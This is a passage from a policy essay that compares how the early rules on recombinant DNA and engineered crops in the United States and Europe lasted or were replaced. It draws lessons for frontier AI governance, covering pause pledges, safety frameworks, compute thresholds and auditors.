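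The four-level physical scale is also still in use, and the Oregon guide still assigns genetically engineered rodents to the lowest level. The NIH moved many experiments down the scale but did not replace it. Thousands of laboratories now share the same levels, and some have the required airlocks and ventilation built in. Setup costs and coordination effects therefore both give laboratories reasons to keep the scale. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on it but abandoned the escalating levels within two and a half years. No other developer had to use Anthropic's levels, and much less depended on them than on the laboratory scale.

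Coordination between countries was looser. In 1976 European scientific bodies compared the NIH's guidelines with British ones. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the European Molecular Biology Organization left each country free to choose, while a European Science Foundation committee recommended the British approach. The two sets of rules could coexist, so neither had to replace the other.

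### The American rules for engineered crops

The NIH guidelines dealt mainly with laboratories, and governments soon needed rules for organisms that companies wanted to grow and sell. In 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework, which relied on existing laws and divided oversight among the Department of Agriculture (USDA), the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. The agencies were meant to judge a new product by its risks, as they would any other crop, food or pesticide.

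In practice, the USDA's 1987 rule depended on how a developer had made the plant. The department had legal authority over plant pests, so its inspection service, APHIS, regulated an engineered plant if the developer had used a plant pest to make it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) explains that this covered most engineered plants at the time, because the usual technique used material from plant pests. But a plant made another way could fall outside the rule, even if it was likely to become a weed. The test worked as a proxy for risk while one technique dominated, much as a compute threshold worked best while most training computation went into pretraining.

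APHIS amended the rule six times between 1988 and 2005, partly to add exemptions and simpler procedures. Replacing it was much harder:

- In 2004 APHIS announced that it would reconsider the rule and might add the risk of plants becoming weeds.
- In 2008 it proposed a new rule and received more than 88,000 comments. It withdrew the proposal in 2015.
- In January 2017 it tried again. This time it received only 203 comments, but it withdrew the proposal that November.
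- In 2020 it issued a new rule, which exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced and assessed others mainly by their new traits.
- In December 2024 a federal judge struck down the 2020 rule, which brought back the old one.

The judge objected that APHIS had wanted for over a decade to consider the risk of weeds, then dropped the idea without addressing its own earlier concerns. It had also failed to respond to a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study, which warned against assuming that the risks of conventionally bred crops were acceptable. The judge did not say that APHIS had to regulate more strictly.

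The case is unusually useful because the court had to consider how much disruption and harm switching back would cause. APHIS warned of disruption after years of reliance on the 2020 rule, and two industry associations predicted harm to farmers and consumers. None of them supplied evidence, and the judge called the record on this point "slight". He did protect past decisions by applying his ruling only to future ones. By then, more than 200 crops had gone through the 2020 rule's procedures, according to the American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update*.

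Litigants can fail to document a real burden, so the judge's finding is only weak evidence that switching was easy. The dates in APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* are stronger evidence. The agency restarted the old permits about five weeks after the ruling and had all the old procedures running again within about three months. Its staff had used those procedures for decades, which probably made it easier to return to the old rule. That experience would have helped less with a completely new rule.

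That experience also helped APHIS replace the old rule in 2020. The agency argued that it had learned from 30 years of risk assessments how to judge engineered plants without field-test data, and the judge accepted this part of its argument. Skills gained under an early rule can therefore make people more confident about replacing it as well as more comfortable keeping it.

The department still wants a change. In May 2026 the USDA asked whether APHIS should keep distinguishing between engineered and conventional organisms, on the grounds that decades of reviews had not revealed distinct risks (*Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act*, 2026). The department planned to propose further exemptions in July but had not published a proposal by 3 August (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings*).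 In November it was still using the restored procedure to consider a new type of corn (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

Meanwhile, APHIS has made the old rule less demanding by no longer doing environmental analyses when it reviews such petitions. It argues that it has no authority to act on the results once it has found that a plant isn't a pest risk.

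Administrative procedure and the court explain the old rule's survival better than the four mechanisms do. In 2015 APHIS withdrew its proposed rule so that it could hold more discussions with interested groups, and in 2017 it cited fears that the new rule would hinder innovation and create two inconsistent systems. The 2020 rule was in force for four years before the court struck it down. Trade may also matter, because exporters need foreign buyers to accept their crops. The department asked about trade in its 2026 request, but that doesn't show that trade had an effect.

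Berg and Singer's explanation is closer to path dependence. They argue that the debate of the 1970s focused on the novelty of the technique, so agencies applied special criteria to anything made with it. Conventionally bred plants faced lighter requirements, even though breeding could introduce unknown genetic changes. Berg and Singer call this a "scientifically indefensible legacy". However, they had helped organise Asilomar and were defending their own field. The 2002 academy study, by contrast, considered genetic engineering a justifiable trigger for regulation. Experts therefore disagreed about whether a better alternative existed, which makes it hard to call the distinction locked in.

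### Europe's rules for genetically modified organisms

The European Community's 1990 directive explicitly regulated the process. Developers needed approval to release any organism whose genes they had altered in a way that does not occur naturally. Two plants with identical DNA could therefore face different rules if one came from genetic engineering and the other from a chance mutation. A stricter law replaced the directive in 2001 but still regulated the process.

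Public opinion is the most obvious reason. Opposition to modified food grew in the late 1990s, after mad cow disease had damaged trust in food regulators, and the EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. Approvals resumed, but the law stayed. If exporters' interests had been decisive, the EU should have weakened the law then. Instead, in 2015 it gave its member states more freedom to ban the growing of approved crops.

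Gene editing, which can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding a gene from another species, posed the next challenge. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the existing law covered organisms made with new mutagenesis techniques, even though those techniques had hardly existed when legislators wrote it. The court was interpreting the law's text, so past investment in the rule played no part in bringing these plants under it.

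The ruling also started the reform. Member states asked for a study in 2019, and the Commission proposed a new law in 2023. The EU adopted it on 17 June 2026, but it will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Although many plant scientists and breeders disliked the ruling, changing the law will have taken ten years.

The new law divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Regulators will treat a plant like a conventional one if they verify that its changes are limited and could have arisen through conventional breeding. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labelling, according to the Commission. The parts of the old rules that matter most to opponents still apply to this second category, and countries may still ban cultivation of these plants. The European Parliament also insisted on keeping plants engineered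 to tolerate herbicides out of the first category, according to Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories*.

The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as a move towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up. The move is only partial, because a plant can enter the lighter category only if its developer used targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis, which transfers genes between plants that could interbreed. Regulators therefore still have to check how the developer made it, and older kinds of modified crop remain under the 2001 law.

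Europe offers some evidence of coordination effects, since a country that wants to trade freely in the single market benefits from common rules. But EU law also binds each country to those rules, so their survival doesn't show that every country would have kept them by choice. Adaptive expectations may also have helped keep the rules in place. A breeder who expected the strict rules to last had little reason to develop modified crops for Europe, which would have left fewer companies to lobby for change. But breeders might have stayed away simply because European shoppers didn't want the product.

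The American and European rules started from different principles, but the American reform of 2020 and the European reform of 2026 both created exemptions for plants that conventional breeding could have produced. This convergence counts against a strong form of lock-in, in which the different starting principles would have kept the rules different. But it took more than thirty years on each side, and the American reform did not last.

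### How far the comparison with AI goes

In both genetic engineering and frontier AI, developers wrote the first rules, nobody could measure the hazard well, and some of the leading developers promised early on to hold back. The two fields are much less alike in what happened to those promises.

The NIH could withhold funding from scientists who broke its guidelines, which gave the guidelines force even though they looked voluntary. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, who may reward them for moving faster. The closest equivalent would be for a government to refuse to buy from any company without adequate safeguards, but that would work only on companies that valued the contracts highly.

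Scientists in the 1970s also competed. In 1971 the biologist James Watson listed ways to force a young virologist, Andrew Lewis, to share hybrid viruses that Lewis thought might be hazardous. But a scientist who joined the moratorium risked losing a discovery to a rival, whereas a company that stops training a frontier model may lose billions of dollars. The moratorium also covered only two kinds of experiment and came with plans for a conference to decide what should follow, while Anthropic's original pause pledge could have stopped its main business for an unknown time.

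Genetic engineering changed more slowly than frontier AI does, which made it easier to learn from experience. Biologists kept using the K-12 strain of E. coli for years, so evidence from 1976 that it was safe was still useful in 1980. Frontier developers release new models every few months, and reassuring test results for one model may be weak evidence that its successor is safe.

The largest difference is the direction in which perceived risk changed. The NIH relaxed its guidelines mainly because of reassuring evidence, as fears about recombinant DNA faded. AI companies weakened their pause pledges while their models were becoming more capable and, in several companies' own judgement, more dangerous. We therefore can't learn from the history of genetic engineering whether weak early rules become stricter when a technology proves more dangerous than expected. California is now considering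 such a tightening for AI.

### Which parts of an early regime last

Some parts of the early rules for genetic engineering lasted much longer than others, and each has a rough equivalent in AI.

| Part of the rules | What happened in genetic engineering | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Ended after about seven months | Pause pledges |
| Required safeguards | The NIH began to relax them after about two and a half years | Safeguards promised in safety frameworks |
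| Test for what the rules cover | Lasted for decades, with exemptions added | Compute thresholds |
| Local review bodies | Still operating after fifty years, with more work | Safety officers and outside auditors |

The NIH could relax its safeguards on its own, using a procedure it had written for that purpose. Changing what the rules covered was harder, because it meant deciding which developers would be exempt from regulation altogether, and opponents could fight that decision in court or in a legislature. The review committees had staff, routines and a steady supply of experiments to approve, and were useful for more than their original task.

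Definitions and review bodies in AI will therefore probably outlast any particular safeguard. California's definition of a frontier model could survive several rewrites of developers' obligations, and auditors who start by checking safety frameworks could later take on other work. Definitions are likely to last longest where changing them requires a new law.

This is a modest inference from one technology and a few sets of rules. The safeguards might also have lasted longer if the early fears had proved correct. Review bodies do not always keep their original role, either. In 2019 the NIH renamed the national committee that had advised on recombinant DNA since the 1970s and ended its reviews of individual gene-therapy trials, while the local committees continued.
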